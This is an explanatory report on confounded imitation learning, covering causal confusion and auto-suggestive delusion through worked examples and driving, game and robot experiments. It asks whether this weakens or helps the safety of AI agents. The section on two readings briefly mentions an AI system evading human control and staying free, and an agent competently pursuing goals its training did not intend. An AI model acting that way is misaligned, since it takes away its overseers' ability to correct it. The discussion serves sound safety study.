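# Does confounded imitation make AI agents safer or only less predictable?

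## What is confounded imitation, and what are the two readings of it?

Imitation learning builds an artificial agent from a record of what someone else did. Engineers collect demonstrations, such as video from the driver's seat of a car together with the driver's steering, throttle and braking, and train a model to predict the action from the situation. In a new situation, the model predicts what the demonstrator would have done and does it. Such an agent is called an imitation learner, or behaviour-cloning agent. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) date the idea to 1964 and say it appeals because it is easy to implement and the agent needs little or no practice in the real environment while it learns.

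A model that can predict a chess grandmaster's moves can also play chess, by making whichever move it predicts. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) uses this example, but argues that in most cases a good predictor of an expert does not yield an equally capable agent.

Large language models fall under the same description. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of their training, a model reads an enormous body of mostly human text and learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. This text is recorded behaviour, because somebody chose the words, often for reasons that the text does not mention. When the model writes, it produces the words that it predicts a person would have produced. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) treats the tokens as actions, and the writers'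 intentions, moods and private information as variables missing from the data. If imitation learning has a general weakness, a pretrained language model inherits it, at least until some later stage of training removes it.

### Shorts and ice cream

The weakness comes from records that omit a confounder, which is a factor, such as the weather, that influences both the demonstrator's action and what happens next. Imitation learning from such records is called confounded imitation.

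Suppose half the days in some region are sunny. On sunny days, a person there wears shorts with probability 0.9 and buys an ice cream with probability 0.8. On other days, both probabilities are 0.1. Given the weather, the two choices are independent, so wearing shorts has no effect on buying ice cream. A model learns from a long diary that records this person's clothes and purchases but not the weather.

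Shorts appear in the diary on half of all days (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5), and nine in ten of those days are sunny (0.45 / 0.5). The chance of ice cream on a day with shorts is therefore

P(ice cream | shorts) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73.

The same calculation gives 0.17 for days without shorts. Shorts are an excellent predictor of ice cream purchases, so the model will do well if it only has to forecast purchases from clothes.

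Now an ice-cream seller uses the model to plan a promotion. The model rates shorts highly, so the seller hands the person a pair every morning and insists on them in all weathers. Half of the mornings are sunny, as before:

P(ice cream | do(shorts)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45.

The seller expected the person to buy ice cream on 73% of days, but the person bought it on 45%, the same as before the promotion. That rate would also stay the same if the seller took the shorts away.

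Both numbers are correct, but one comes from conditioning on an action and the other from intervening on it. Conditioning treats the action as evidence about its hidden causes. If someone has put on shorts, it is probably sunny, so ice cream is likely. Intervening, usually written "do" as in the second formula, treats the action as set from outside, so it is no evidence about those causes. If the seller supplied the shorts, the chance of sun stays at one half. The model's statistics are right, and the error is using the conditional probability to predict the result of an intervention.

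An imitation learner runs into this problem because its own actions are interventions. The demonstrator acted on the hidden factor, but the learner cannot see that factor and acts on a prediction of what the demonstrator would do. Ortega and colleagues argue that the learner should therefore infer nothing about the hidden factor from its own actions. Treating those actions as evidence about the factor is an error called an auto-suggestive delusion.

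*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) formally defines confounded imitation using a latent variable that the expert observes and the imitator does not. This variable stays constant through each demonstration and affects both the recorded states and the recorded actions. In the diary example, it is the day's weather.

### Faults that look alike

Writers on imitation learning often use "causal confusion" for two different faults. In the first, the demonstrator acts on information that the learner cannot observe. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a driver who reacts to honking while the car's sensors record only images, so the cause of the reaction is missing from the data.

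In the second fault, the learner can observe the cause of the expert's action but relies on something else. de Haan and colleagues imagine a camera that records both the road and the dashboard, where a lamp lights up whenever the driver brakes. Because the lamp and the braking almost always occur together in the recordings, the model learns to brake when the lamp is on, even though the recordings also show the pedestrian who made the driver brake. When the model drives, the lamp stays off until the car brakes. Covering the dashboard improves this car's driving by removing information, whereas the car that cannot hear horns needs more information, from a microphone.

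Researchers don't always follow this distinction in their terminology. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, reserves "causal confusion" for the lamp type, in which the learner sees every input to the expert's decision but doesn't know which ones mattered. Pfrommer and colleagues use the term for both types but study only the one in which the inputs are visible. *GABRIL* (2025), which uses records of where humans looked to guide a learner's attention, describes causal confusion as attention to irrelevant and non-causal factors.

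Researchers also dispute whether the lamp type involves a confounder at all. De Haan and colleagues say it does, because the previous state and action influence both what the camera sees now and what the driver does now. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) answer that those earlier states and actions are in the record, so nothing is hidden. They argue that plain copying would find the right rule given unlimited data covering every situation and a model flexible enough to represent the expert's policy. They therefore attribute the problem to limited data or an overly restricted model, though they concede that a truly unobserved confounder would do damage even with infinite data. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) observe that one can still model the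 lamp type as if a hidden factor acted on both earlier states and current actions. The dispute is partly about terminology, but it matters for any forecast because a fault is less of a barrier if more data could in principle fix it.

The broad sense is more useful for a question about risk. Causal confusion is a learner's reliance on a correlation that holds in its training data but stops holding when the learner itself acts. Hidden knowledge and visible by-products can both cause it.

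Shao and colleagues add a complication on the hidden side: some factors escape the expert as well. Their example is an airline. The staff who set profit margins know about seasons and outside events that the dataset omits. Operating costs also move the final price, and the staff do not know those costs when they choose the margin. A learner that simply copies prices from their history estimates

E[price | history] = (the staff's average choice, given that history) + E[cost noise | history].

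The last term does harm because it does not average out to zero. The noise also affected the history from which the learner predicts, so the learner attributes movements caused by the costs to the staff and can perform arbitrarily worse than they do.

Both kinds of causal confusion differ from the ordinary build-up of small copying errors, which affects every imperfect imitator. That build-up comes from distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and those met in use. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a learner that deviates slightly from the expert, reaches a state the expert rarely visited, and deviates further because it has few examples to follow there. Spencer and colleagues restate an earlier theorem on how large this effect can be. If a learner disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of decisions in the expert's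 own situations, its extra mistakes over a task of T decisions can grow as T²ε, whereas they would grow only as Tε if each slip stayed isolated. For a learner that errs once in a thousand decisions on a 100-step task, isolated slips would add up to 0.1 mistakes on average, compared with a worst case of 10.

Better copying reduces error build-up, and perfect copying eliminates it. Ortega and colleagues contrast this with hidden knowledge, where a latent variable is missing and the bias remains however expressive the model and however plentiful the data. With visible by-products, the two problems are harder to separate because each makes the other worse. For example, a car that has learned to brake because it was braking a moment ago will keep braking after one mistaken touch of the brake. Some of what engineers call error build-up may well be an effect of causal confusion, and de Haan and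 colleagues think it often is.

### Competence, safety and predictability

Calling a confused agent "worse" could mean that it is less competent, less safe or less predictable. Competence is how well an agent achieves its task in the situations it meets. Safety is how little harm it does, whether it succeeds or fails. Predictability is how well an observer can say in advance where the agent will fail and what it will do then.

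Competence, predictability and safety can easily occur without one another. A stopped clock is incompetent but entirely predictable, and it is harmless unless someone relies on it for the time. Well-written ransomware is competent and largely predictable to anyone who has studied it, but it is not safe. Incompetence prevents harms that take skill to cause, but not those that take skill to avoid, such as car crashes.

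Predictability also depends on the observer. An engineer who knows that the car takes its cue to brake from its own dashboard lamp can predict exactly when it will fail to stop. A colleague who has seen only its scores on held-out recordings (those kept back from training as a check) would call it a good driver and have no warning that this was wrong. The ice-cream promotion's shortfall of 28 percentage points is likewise steady, and anyone who knows the weather figures can calculate it, but someone who doesn't suspect that the weather matters can't explain it. An agent's confusion is separate from an observer's ignorance, though a single missing variable can cause both.

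### The two readings

No one in this debate disputes the arithmetic in the shorts example. They disagree about what the same error would mean in an agent that does more than sell ice cream, and about how long the error would last.

On the optimistic reading, causal confusion sets a competence cap, an upper limit on what an imitation learner can achieve. An agent that mistakes signs for causes will form plans that fail when it carries them out, and longer plans give it more chances to fail. The catastrophes that worry safety researchers most, such as an AI system evading human control and staying free, would take many steps in circumstances that no demonstrator recorded. Training on more text does not raise the cap, because the text omits the same variables. An agent built by imitation alone would therefore lack the competence that the worst outcomes require, and developers might choose to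 leave the limit in place.

Few people have argued this at length, and a reader has to piece it together from several authors. Douglas and colleagues suggest keeping the limit in one paragraph near the end of a paper that is mostly about removing it. They propose designing training data so that a model simulates powerful agents with mistaken beliefs about what they can control, as an aid to scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work people cannot fully check). *OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence*, a comment in the online discussion that includes the shorts example, classes causal confusion as much more a matter of capabilities than of alignment (whether a system pursues what its makers intend). "OOD" means "out of distribution", or unlike the training data, and "x-risk" means existential risk. Someone replied in the same thread that larger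 models trained on fixed records may stay causally confused, and so would probably not count as general intelligence. Neither writer offers this as reassurance, and the original commenter thinks superintelligence has more likely ways to kill people.

On the pessimistic reading, a confused agent still acts, and its confusion makes it less predictable without making it harmless. It may be skilled at most of what it does and wrong about one thing that matters. *OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence* quotes a warning about a model that competently pursues changes in the world that do not serve its training objective. Such an agent fails in situations unlike those in the training records, so good results on held-out records do not reveal these failures. The cap may also be temporary. Douglas and colleagues expect both of the limits they study to fade under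 on-policy training, which is further training on situations produced by the agent's own actions. They describe training on a model's own outputs as central to many of the techniques that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. The same work that makes the product useful would then remove the protection of anyone relying on the cap for safety.

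## How does hidden information mislead an agent that copies?

The person in shorts made only two choices, one about clothes and one about ice cream. Most agents act repeatedly, and before each action they consult a history that includes their own earlier actions. A model trained on an expert's record processes that history as if the expert had produced it. Ortega and colleagues worked out the consequences in a game small enough to follow by hand.

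### The prize and the frog

One of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. Someone tells the expert where the prize is, and the expert opens that box. Here θ is the box with the prize, a is the box the expert opens, and o is what comes out. A model learns from a long record of a and o that omits θ.

The model first has to predict which box the expert will open. Without θ, it can only average over the two arrangements:

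P(a = 1) = P(a = 1 | θ = 1) × 0.5 + P(a = 1 | θ = 2) × 0.5 = 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5.

Only one arrangement fits the expert's choice to open box 1, so P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = 1, and the chance of a prize is also 1. This correctly predicts the expert's results, since every box the expert opened had a prize in it.

When the model plays, it draws a box from its own prediction, which amounts to tossing a coin. If the toss picks box 1, the model conditions on a = 1, as before, and assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1. If the toss picks box 2, it assigns probability 1 to box 2 instead. This is the auto-suggestive delusion, in which the model treats its own random choice as evidence of where the prize is. That inference would be sound only if someone who knew θ had made the choice.

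The correct calculation differs by one factor. After an action and an outcome, Bayes' rule gives

conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The factor P(a | θ) is the probability that the expert would choose this action if θ were the truth. It belongs in the calculation when the expert chose. When the agent chose without knowing θ, the factor has to go, and everything else stays. Before the box is open there is no outcome to learn from either, so the belief remains at 0.5, and so does the chance of a prize.

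The rule for intervening depends on a causal assumption that can't be inferred from the record. Suppose a magician waits for the expert to choose a box, then puts the prize in it. The record would look the same, with each box opened half the time and a prize every time. But opening box 1 would now guarantee a prize, whoever opened it. Ortega and colleagues point out more generally that the effect of an intervention depends on whether the action comes before or after the hidden variable in the chain of causes. They conclude that imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions.

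Douglas and colleagues give an example with the same structure, set in a stock market. An expert can tell from intuition or private data whether a stock is about to rise or fall, and always trades at a profit. A model trained on the trades and profits, but without the expert's foresight, buys or sells at random. It makes money half the time, but it always predicts a profit because every trade in its training data made one.

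Ignorance and delusion cause separate losses in this market. Anyone who trades without the foresight will lose on half the trades, even an agent that reasons perfectly about interventions. Delusion adds a false forecast, which costs money only if a later decision depends on it. A trader who knew the odds were even might stake less or stay out of the market, but the deluded trader sees no reason to do either because it trusts its forecast.

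### Two levers

In repeated play, the false belief can affect the agent's later choices. Suppose there are two levers, A and B. The good lever pays a coin with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and A and B are equally likely to be the good one. The expert knows which lever is good and always pulls it. The good lever stays the same for the whole run, so an agent without the expert's knowledge has time to find it.

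An imitation learner starts by pulling a lever at random, say A, and A does not pay. Its belief that A is the good lever should now be

P(A good | do(A), no coin) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2.

Conditioning puts the expert's choice probabilities back in:

P(A good | A, no coin) = (0.5 × 1 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 × 0.8) = 1.

Because the expert never pulls the bad lever, once the imitator has pulled A, even by its own choice, it assigns zero probability to B being the good lever. No number of empty pulls can raise that probability, so the imitator pulls A forever.

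In half of all runs, the first pull happens to hit the good lever, and the imitator earns 0.8 coins per pull, the same as the expert. In the other half it earns 0.2, so its average is 0.5.

An agent that treats its pulls as interventions does better. It pulls each lever with a probability equal to its current belief that the lever is the good one, a standard method called Thompson sampling. It too earns 0.5 on average from the first pull, because it starts out equally ignorant. Its expected payoff then rises to 0.61 on the second pull and 0.78 on the eleventh, and approaches 0.8 after that. A lucky first pull does not commit it to one lever. If A pays at once, its belief that A is the good lever rises to 0.8, which leaves a one-in-five chance that it tries B next.

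An agent that has no memory and tosses a coin before every pull averages 0.5 coins per pull, the same as the imitator. Over 100 pulls, the coin-tosser collects about 50 coins in nearly every run, while the imitator collects about 80 or about 20. The delusion lowers the imitator's average below what was achievable and also spreads its runs so far apart that the average describes none of them. Within a run, anyone who has seen the imitator's first pull knows every later one, but they can't tell whether these pulls are right unless they know which lever is good.

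The fault caps the agent's average competence, but half of the runs still perform at the full level of the expert. A developer who relied on the cap to keep an agent from succeeding at something dangerous would be protected in only half of the runs.

Ortega and colleagues simulated a noisier version with five levers. Their expert pulled the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best lever paid out with probability 0.75, and the others with probability 0.25. They printed three runs of twenty pulls for each way of updating. In the conditioning runs, the agent treated its own pulls as evidence. Two of these runs settled on a bad lever and collected 5 and 7 payouts, while the third happened to settle on the best lever and collected 15, the highest total of the six. All three intervening runs ended up mostly on the best lever, after more trial and error, and collected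 10, 10 and 12. Three runs of each kind can illustrate a pattern but are too few to measure it.

### Better experts, worse copies

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, tested the same kind of game over a wide range of settings. They varied how often the expert erred and how often the feedback was false, and ran 100 trials of 2,000 pulls at each setting. In some settings, an imitator that treated all the earlier pulls as the expert's did as well as the expert in the long run. In others it "latched", meaning that it picked a lever at random and repeated it indefinitely, and it matched the expert in only one episode out of five, the rate expected by chance. A small change in either error rate could cause an abrupt switch between the two outcomes. Swamy and colleagues describe the effect as "difficult to predict and hedge against".

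The two levers show where the jump comes from. Let the expert now make occasional mistakes, and let the imitator pull A from a starting belief of 0.5 and get nothing. If the expert is right 90% of the time, the imitator's belief in A becomes

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69.

Its confidence in A has gone up because it pulled A, even though A failed to pay. With an expert who is right only 70% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.37, and the imitator begins to lean towards B. The break-even point is 80%, where the expert's choices indicate the good lever exactly as reliably as the payouts do. Above that point, if an imitator has settled on the wrong lever, its own pulls reinforce the mistake more, on average, than the payouts correct it, and it may never recover. The payouts always correct the mistake eventually if the expert is right less than 80% of the time.

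So a more skilled expert can produce a worse imitator. In simulations by Swamy and colleagues, the imitator likewise coped with a wider range of feedback noise when the expert erred more often. Anyone who knew both error rates could calculate in advance whether an imitator would cope, but for most real records nobody has measured either.

*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* states that, in general, the size of the delusion depends on how much of the evidence about the hidden variable comes from the expert's choices and how much comes from the way the world responds. The delusion is large when the expert behaves consistently and the outcomes are noisy, or when the hidden variable always shapes the expert's behaviour but only sometimes affects what happens. The paper's example seems to be of the second kind. Drivers who have heard a forecast of ice slow down, even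 where they cannot see the ice. A self-driving car without the forecast could take its own high speed as a sign that there is no ice, and the road may give it little evidence to the contrary until it has to brake or turn.

At the other extreme, the fault can vanish if the observations are rich enough to reveal the hidden variable, because conditioning and intervening then give nearly the same answer. Ortega and colleagues expect this to hold in many practical domains.

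### An agent that expects to play like the average

Douglas and colleagues describe a second fault, predictor-policy incoherence, in which the missing variable is the player's identity. It arises when someone turns a predictor into an agent by asking it which action a player takes in games that end in success.

Their example is a three-round game in which the player puts down a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds always win. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins with probability 1/2, and any sequence that starts with a diamond but includes a heart loses. The best plan is to play a diamond every round.

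The model learns from players who choose at random, so each of the eight possible sequences has probability 1/8. Wins that begin with a diamond come from a single sequence and have total probability 1/8. Wins that begin with a heart have probability 4/8 × 1/2 = 1/4. Therefore

P(diamond first | win) = (1/8) / (1/8 + 1/4) = 1/3.

The prediction is accurate, since two thirds of the winners in the record opened with a heart, but it is poor advice for the agent. If the agent opened with a diamond, it would go on to play diamonds every time, because no other continuation appears among the wins. Its first choice reflects how random players would have finished the game, even though the agent would have finished it perfectly. If it samples from these probabilities, it wins 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 of its games, well above the random players' 3/8 but well below the 1 it would get by always opening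 with a diamond.

The error grows with the length of the plan. In a ten-round version that still required diamonds throughout, the probability of opening with a diamond would fall from 1/3 to 1/257. The error shrinks when the record includes more skilled play. If one player in five always played the best strategy in the three-round game, the probability would rise to 0.6.

Incoherence therefore makes an agent too cautious about plans that need several good moves in a row, while delusion makes it too confident about the consequences of moves it has already made. The optimistic reading depends on agents failing at long plans, so incoherence fits it better than delusion does. But the plan an incoherent agent prefers is not necessarily less harmful than the one it avoids.

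### When copying works anyway

Imitation often succeeds even though hidden variables are common. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) shows when it must succeed. The paper starts from a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, and assumes that the record does not include the reward. It calls the expert's performance "imitable" if the record determines a policy that reproduces the expert's distribution of rewards in every world that fits the diagram.

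Plain copying works when the imitator sees everything the expert acts on and no hidden factor influences both the expert's action and anything else. When the imitator sees less, Zhang and colleagues prove that imitation is possible if and only if the imitator can observe a set of variables, Z, that meets what they call the π-backdoor criterion. Z meets it if, after the arrows leading out of the action are deleted from the causal diagram so that the action has no effects, the action and the reward are independent given Z. The imitator should then copy the expert's choice probabilities given Z. The criterion means that, once Z is known, the expert's choice must carry no further information about the outcome, apart from what the choice itself causes.

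Their example is a drone that films highway traffic from above. It records the positions and speeds of the cars but not the tail lights of the car in front, which affect both what the driver behind does and how well it turns out. In a version where every variable is 0 or 1, the driver always scores 1 and the copy averages 0.5. If the lights affected the driver's choice but not how well it turned out, copying from the visible variables would match the driver exactly. For example, if a driver speeds up whenever a favourite song comes on, an agent can imitate them well enough by speeding up equally often at random.

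An imitator can also infer a hidden variable from what it can see. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) shows this with the car that cannot hear horns. If the positions of the surrounding cars determine when a horn sounds, an imitator that sees all of those cars can work out when it sounds and drive as well as the human. Without its side camera, the imitator's score drops from perfect to 0.5.

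Zhang and colleagues found a case where giving an imitator every available variable made it perform less like the expert. They modified real highway recordings so that a car on the left braked in response to both the hidden tail light and the weather, and the weather also affected the reward. An imitator that used only the front car's speed matched the expert's rewards almost exactly, with a distance of 0.0018, where 0 is a perfect match. For an imitator that also used the left car's braking, the distance was 0.2937. Once the left car's braking is known, the tail light and the weather become informative about each other. If the left car braked while the tail light was off, for example, bad weather is the more likely explanation. The expert's reaction to the light therefore carries information about the weather that the imitator's action lacks, because the imitator can't see the light.

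Most tasks take more than one action, and checking each action separately is not enough. In one of Kumor and colleagues' examples, the expert's first move depends on a hidden bit, and the second depends on a visible clue tied to the same bit. The imitator has to guess the first move and then copies the expert's response to the clue. Its two moves no longer fit together, and it scores 0.5 where the expert scores 1.

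Their sequential criterion therefore works backwards from the last action, replacing the expert's later actions with the imitator's before checking each earlier one. An earlier action passes if it meets the single-action test in this altered diagram, or if the later actions have cut off its influence on the reward. The second condition allows an imitator to make mistakes that it can later undo, like a driver who joins a motorway in the wrong lane and changes lanes before the exit. Kumor and colleagues prove that the criterion, like the single-action version, is necessary and sufficient.

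A failed test guarantees only that some world consistent with the diagram will defeat every imitator, and the proofs construct such worlds on purpose. Kumor and colleagues also drew 10,000 random worlds for each of several diagrams. For one diagram where perfect imitation is provably impossible, ordinary copying missed the expert's average reward by only 0.19% on average. Zhang and colleagues show that the actual probabilities in a record sometimes permit imitation that the diagram alone would rule out. The theorems establish that a gap between imitator and expert can exist in a given kind of task, but supporting a claim about a competence cap requires knowing how large the gap is in the tasks that matter.

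The standard also requires the imitator to match the expert from the first move, which no imitator could do with the two levers. Swamy and colleagues require a match only in the long run, and show that this is possible under two conditions. The history must eventually reveal the hidden variable, which it would not do if the good lever changed at random before every pull. Early mistakes must also be recoverable. Pulling the wrong lever loses a few coins, but a car that can detect ice only by skidding may crash before the imitator can correct its driving. Even when both conditions hold, an imitator that conditions on its own actions can still latch.

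Other researchers use statistical structure in the recorded data. Shao and colleagues use the earlier history of a run as an instrument, meaning a variable that affects the recorded inputs but is unrelated to the hidden noise. This lets the learner separate the expert's rule from the noise. In simulated control tasks, their method outperformed earlier causal approaches. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (Zeng, Nie and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to confounders that influence actions over several time steps, and gives a test for whether a candidate instrument is valid.

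Someone must supply a causal diagram before the graphical criteria can be applied, and Kumor and colleagues regard this requirement as unavoidable for any agent that operates among hidden variables. Engineers can sketch a plausible diagram for a stretch of highway, but nobody has one of everything that led people to write what they wrote on the internet.

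## How do confounded imitators fail in driving, games and robotics?

Researchers can seldom list the hidden variables behind a set of recordings, but they can plant a misleading cue in the training data and watch how the agent responds. Many experiments on causal confusion do this, so we learn more from them about visible by-products, like the dashboard lamp, than about hidden knowledge, like the unheard horn. To judge risk, we need to know what the agent did when it failed, whether a second training run failed in the same way, and whether a tester could have predicted the failure from held-out demonstrations.

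### A digit in the corner of the screen

In 2019, de Haan and colleagues trained pairs of agents with identical networks on identical demonstrations, but gave one agent in each pair an extra input, the action the demonstrator had just taken. They used three Atari games (Pong, Enduro and UpNDown) and two control problems: MountainCar, in which a car with a weak engine has to climb out of a valley, and Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In the Atari games, the extra input was a white digit in the lower left corner of the picture. When the agent played for itself, the digit showed the agent's own last action.

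Agents with and without the extra digit in their input both predicted the demonstrator's actions on held-out recordings with almost no error. When they played, agents without the digit approached the demonstrator's score as the number of demonstrations grew, while agents with it needed many more demonstrations to get there, or never did. In Pong, the agent with the digit scored worse even though its held-out error was lower.

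The gap appeared in all five tasks, always in the same direction. De Haan and colleagues measured scores, so their results are less informative about how the failing agents behaved.

They also pointed to a case in which nobody had planted a cue. Wang and colleagues had trained two models to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, one with the car's past positions as input and one without. The model with past positions predicted held-out driving better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. When driving, it covered about half the distance the other model did, needed 2.94 interventions against 1.30, and had 6.49 collisions against 3.38. The collision counts varied so much that they are weak evidence on their own, but all the driving measures favour the model without past positions.

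### Cars that will not restart

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) studied a cue that arises naturally in traffic. The demonstrator was a program that drove through a simulated town with access to the full map and every other vehicle's position. The imitator had only a camera image, its own speed and a navigation command, such as "take the next right".

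In the recordings, a stationary car nearly always stayed still in the next frame, because most stops last much longer than a frame. The imitator learned to associate low speed with leaving the throttle alone. It stopped too often and had trouble setting off again, which Codevilla and colleagues call the inertia problem. They attributed a failed trip to inertia if the car had stood still without trying the throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures rose as they increased the training data from 2 to 100 hours. They attribute this to the extra hours mostly repeating the most common behaviour.

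Codevilla and colleagues reduced the problem by training the driving network to also predict the car's speed from the image. In a new town with new weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though some cars still failed to restart.

Held-out recordings are a poor check for this fault, because a model that keeps a stopped car stopped is wrong only about the few recorded frames in which the driver pulls away. Codevilla and colleagues used two hours of held-out driving to decide when to stop training, and the resulting models still had the inertia problem.

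A car that won't move is a fairly mild failure, at least if nobody is close behind it. The same study also shows that testing one trained model may tell us little about the next. Codevilla and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their random seed, which determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. In dense traffic in the unfamiliar town, one model had far more collisions. It seemed to have learned a less general rule for braking, and tended to run into the back of other cars. The other model crashed less and completed more trips, but it often ran out of time because it kept stopping when there was no danger.

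Over twelve training runs, the success rate in dense traffic could change by up to 42%. Pretraining the network on ordinary photographs reduced this variation only to 38%, although on empty roads it reduced it from 23% to 4%. Codevilla and colleagues treat this variation as a separate problem from causal confusion, and their comparison does not trace the collisions to any one misleading cue. Whatever the cause, a tester who sees one model stop too much cannot tell from this that another model trained the same way will brake too late.

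### Copying the last action

The digit, the past positions and the standing car each reveal what the driver was doing a moment ago. Wen, Lin and colleagues named the resulting failure the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020). It arises when an expert's actions change slowly and the learner can work out the previous action from what it sees.

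Suppose a recording contains 100 decisions at a traffic light. The driver brakes for the first 60 and uses the throttle for the other 40. A policy that brakes at the start and then always repeats the driver's previous action is right 99% of the time, missing only the first decision after the light changes. When the policy drives the car, it repeats its own previous action instead, so it never stops braking.

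To test this, Wen and colleagues trained imitators to control six simulated bodies. They hid the velocities, so an agent needed two successive observations to work out how it was moving. They measured how accurately they could predict each agent's next action from its last nine. In all six tasks, the imitator was easier to predict than the expert it copied. The prediction error was about a third as large for a running body called Half-Cheetah, and an eighth as large for Hopper. The more an imitator repeated itself compared with its expert, the smaller the share of the expert's reward it tended to earn.

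Some Half-Cheetahs never started to move. A two-legged walker kept its right knee extended when it should have bent it, and fell over. The failing agents kept doing what they were already doing when they should have changed. A copycat that starts from rest may therefore do nothing, but one driving a moving car would keep it moving. An observer who knows that an agent is a copycat can predict its next action unusually well.

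The low scores were fairly consistent across training runs. Five walkers trained from different starting weights earned 592 on average, with a standard deviation of 124, while the expert earned 2,428. On Hopper the average was 293, with a standard deviation of 83, while the expert earned 1,780.

Again, the agent with the higher held-out error performed better. Wen and colleagues trained a second kind of imitator to discard information about the previous action from its observations, except what also helped predict the next one. On Hopper, this imitator's error on held-out recordings was more than ten times that of the plain imitator (0.00948 against 0.00089), but it earned more than twice the reward (683 against 293).

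Their results also qualify the claim that extra information makes imitators worse. In five of the six tasks, the plain imitator did better with two observations than with one. On Half-Cheetah, it scored 820 with two and −38 with one. The second observation supplied the missing velocity as well as the shortcut, and in most tasks the velocity helped more than the shortcut hurt.

In *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning*, Kanervisto, Karttunen and Hautamäki (2020) left past frames out of their agent's input because including them had hurt performance in their tests. The agent came fifth in a competition with 40 participants. It reliably gathered wood and made a crafting table, but then rarely put the table down, even when it needed the table to make the next tool.

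When Kanervisto and colleagues hard-coded the crafting steps, the scores of three agents trained with the same set-up rose by 30%, 37% and 92%, so the same kind of gap had held them back to very different degrees. Stopping training at a different moment could also move the average score from 9.5 to 13.1. Misleading cues may not be why the agents struggled with crafting, since an imitator can fail in a strange and specific way without being causally confused. The researchers suspected that the cause was how rarely crafting steps appear in the recordings, although the agents had no trouble choosing some other actions that were just as rare.

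### What the same digit costs in fifteen games

These early experiments used small networks, and several of them added the cue by hand. Later studies have found the same weakness and tried to correct it. *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) found that a standard imitator copies its previous action when its input includes that action, and reports better results from an agent that plans before each move. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) proposes OREO, a method that hides whole objects at random during training so that the network relies less on any one of them.

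*GABRIL* measures how much a planted cue harms imitators over a wider range of tasks. The researchers recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games, along with where the players looked. For each game, they trained eight plain imitators on normal pictures and eight on pictures with the previous action shown in the corner, then tested every model with 100 seeds.

The digit lowered the imitator's average score in all 15 games. The loss was 1% in Freeway and 64% in DemonAttack, with a median of 26% across the games. Someone who knew about the digit could have predicted that the agents would play worse, but would have had no obvious way to tell by how much.

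GABRIL trains the network to be most active in the parts of the picture where the human players looked. In the games with the digit, this raised scores by 27% on average over plain imitation. In Qbert, where the digit had cut the score from 8,646 to 3,597, using the gaze data raised it to 5,840, recovering a little under half of the loss. In UpNDown, it made almost no difference. The paper's headline figure of 179% compares GABRIL's gain with the gains of rival methods, so it does not mean that scores nearly tripled.

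In a driving simulator, GABRIL improved on plain imitation by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on unfamiliar ones. The researchers trained only one driving model per method, so another seed might not show the same benefit. They also note that GABRIL is not designed for the copycat problem. Gaze data shows which parts of a picture matter, but an agent can focus on those parts and still repeat its last action.

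### Irrelevant cubes

In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a cue that, unlike the digit, does not change when the agent acts. In their simulation, a two-armed robot learned to pick up a red cube with one arm and pass it to the other. During training, six other cubes were in the scene, always in the same colours and positions. The researchers removed these cubes for the test, which should have made the task easier, if anything.

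The experiment used a standard imitation method called the Action Chunking Transformer (ACT), which predicts a sequence of movements at a time. ACT completed 89% of the transfers with the six cubes present and 23% without them. When the six cubes were absent, the arm still touched the red cube in 87% of attempts, rather than freezing or flailing, but it lifted the cube in only 54%.

| Stage reached | ACT, extra cubes present | ACT, extra cubes removed | Causal-ACT, extra cubes removed |
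|---|---|---|---|
| Touched the red cube | 99% | 87% | 88% |
| Lifted it | 96% | 54% | 84% |
| Passed it to the other arm | 89% | 23% | 82% |

The robot's performance fell more at the later step of the task. After the extra cubes were removed, it lifted about 62% of the cubes it touched and passed on about 43% of those it lifted, compared with 97% and 93% in the training scene. This fits the optimistic reading's claim that a confused agent has more trouble with longer plans, although an eight-second task is weak evidence about plans that last for days. The robot could also still reach and grasp, which is the part of the task that could hurt someone nearby.

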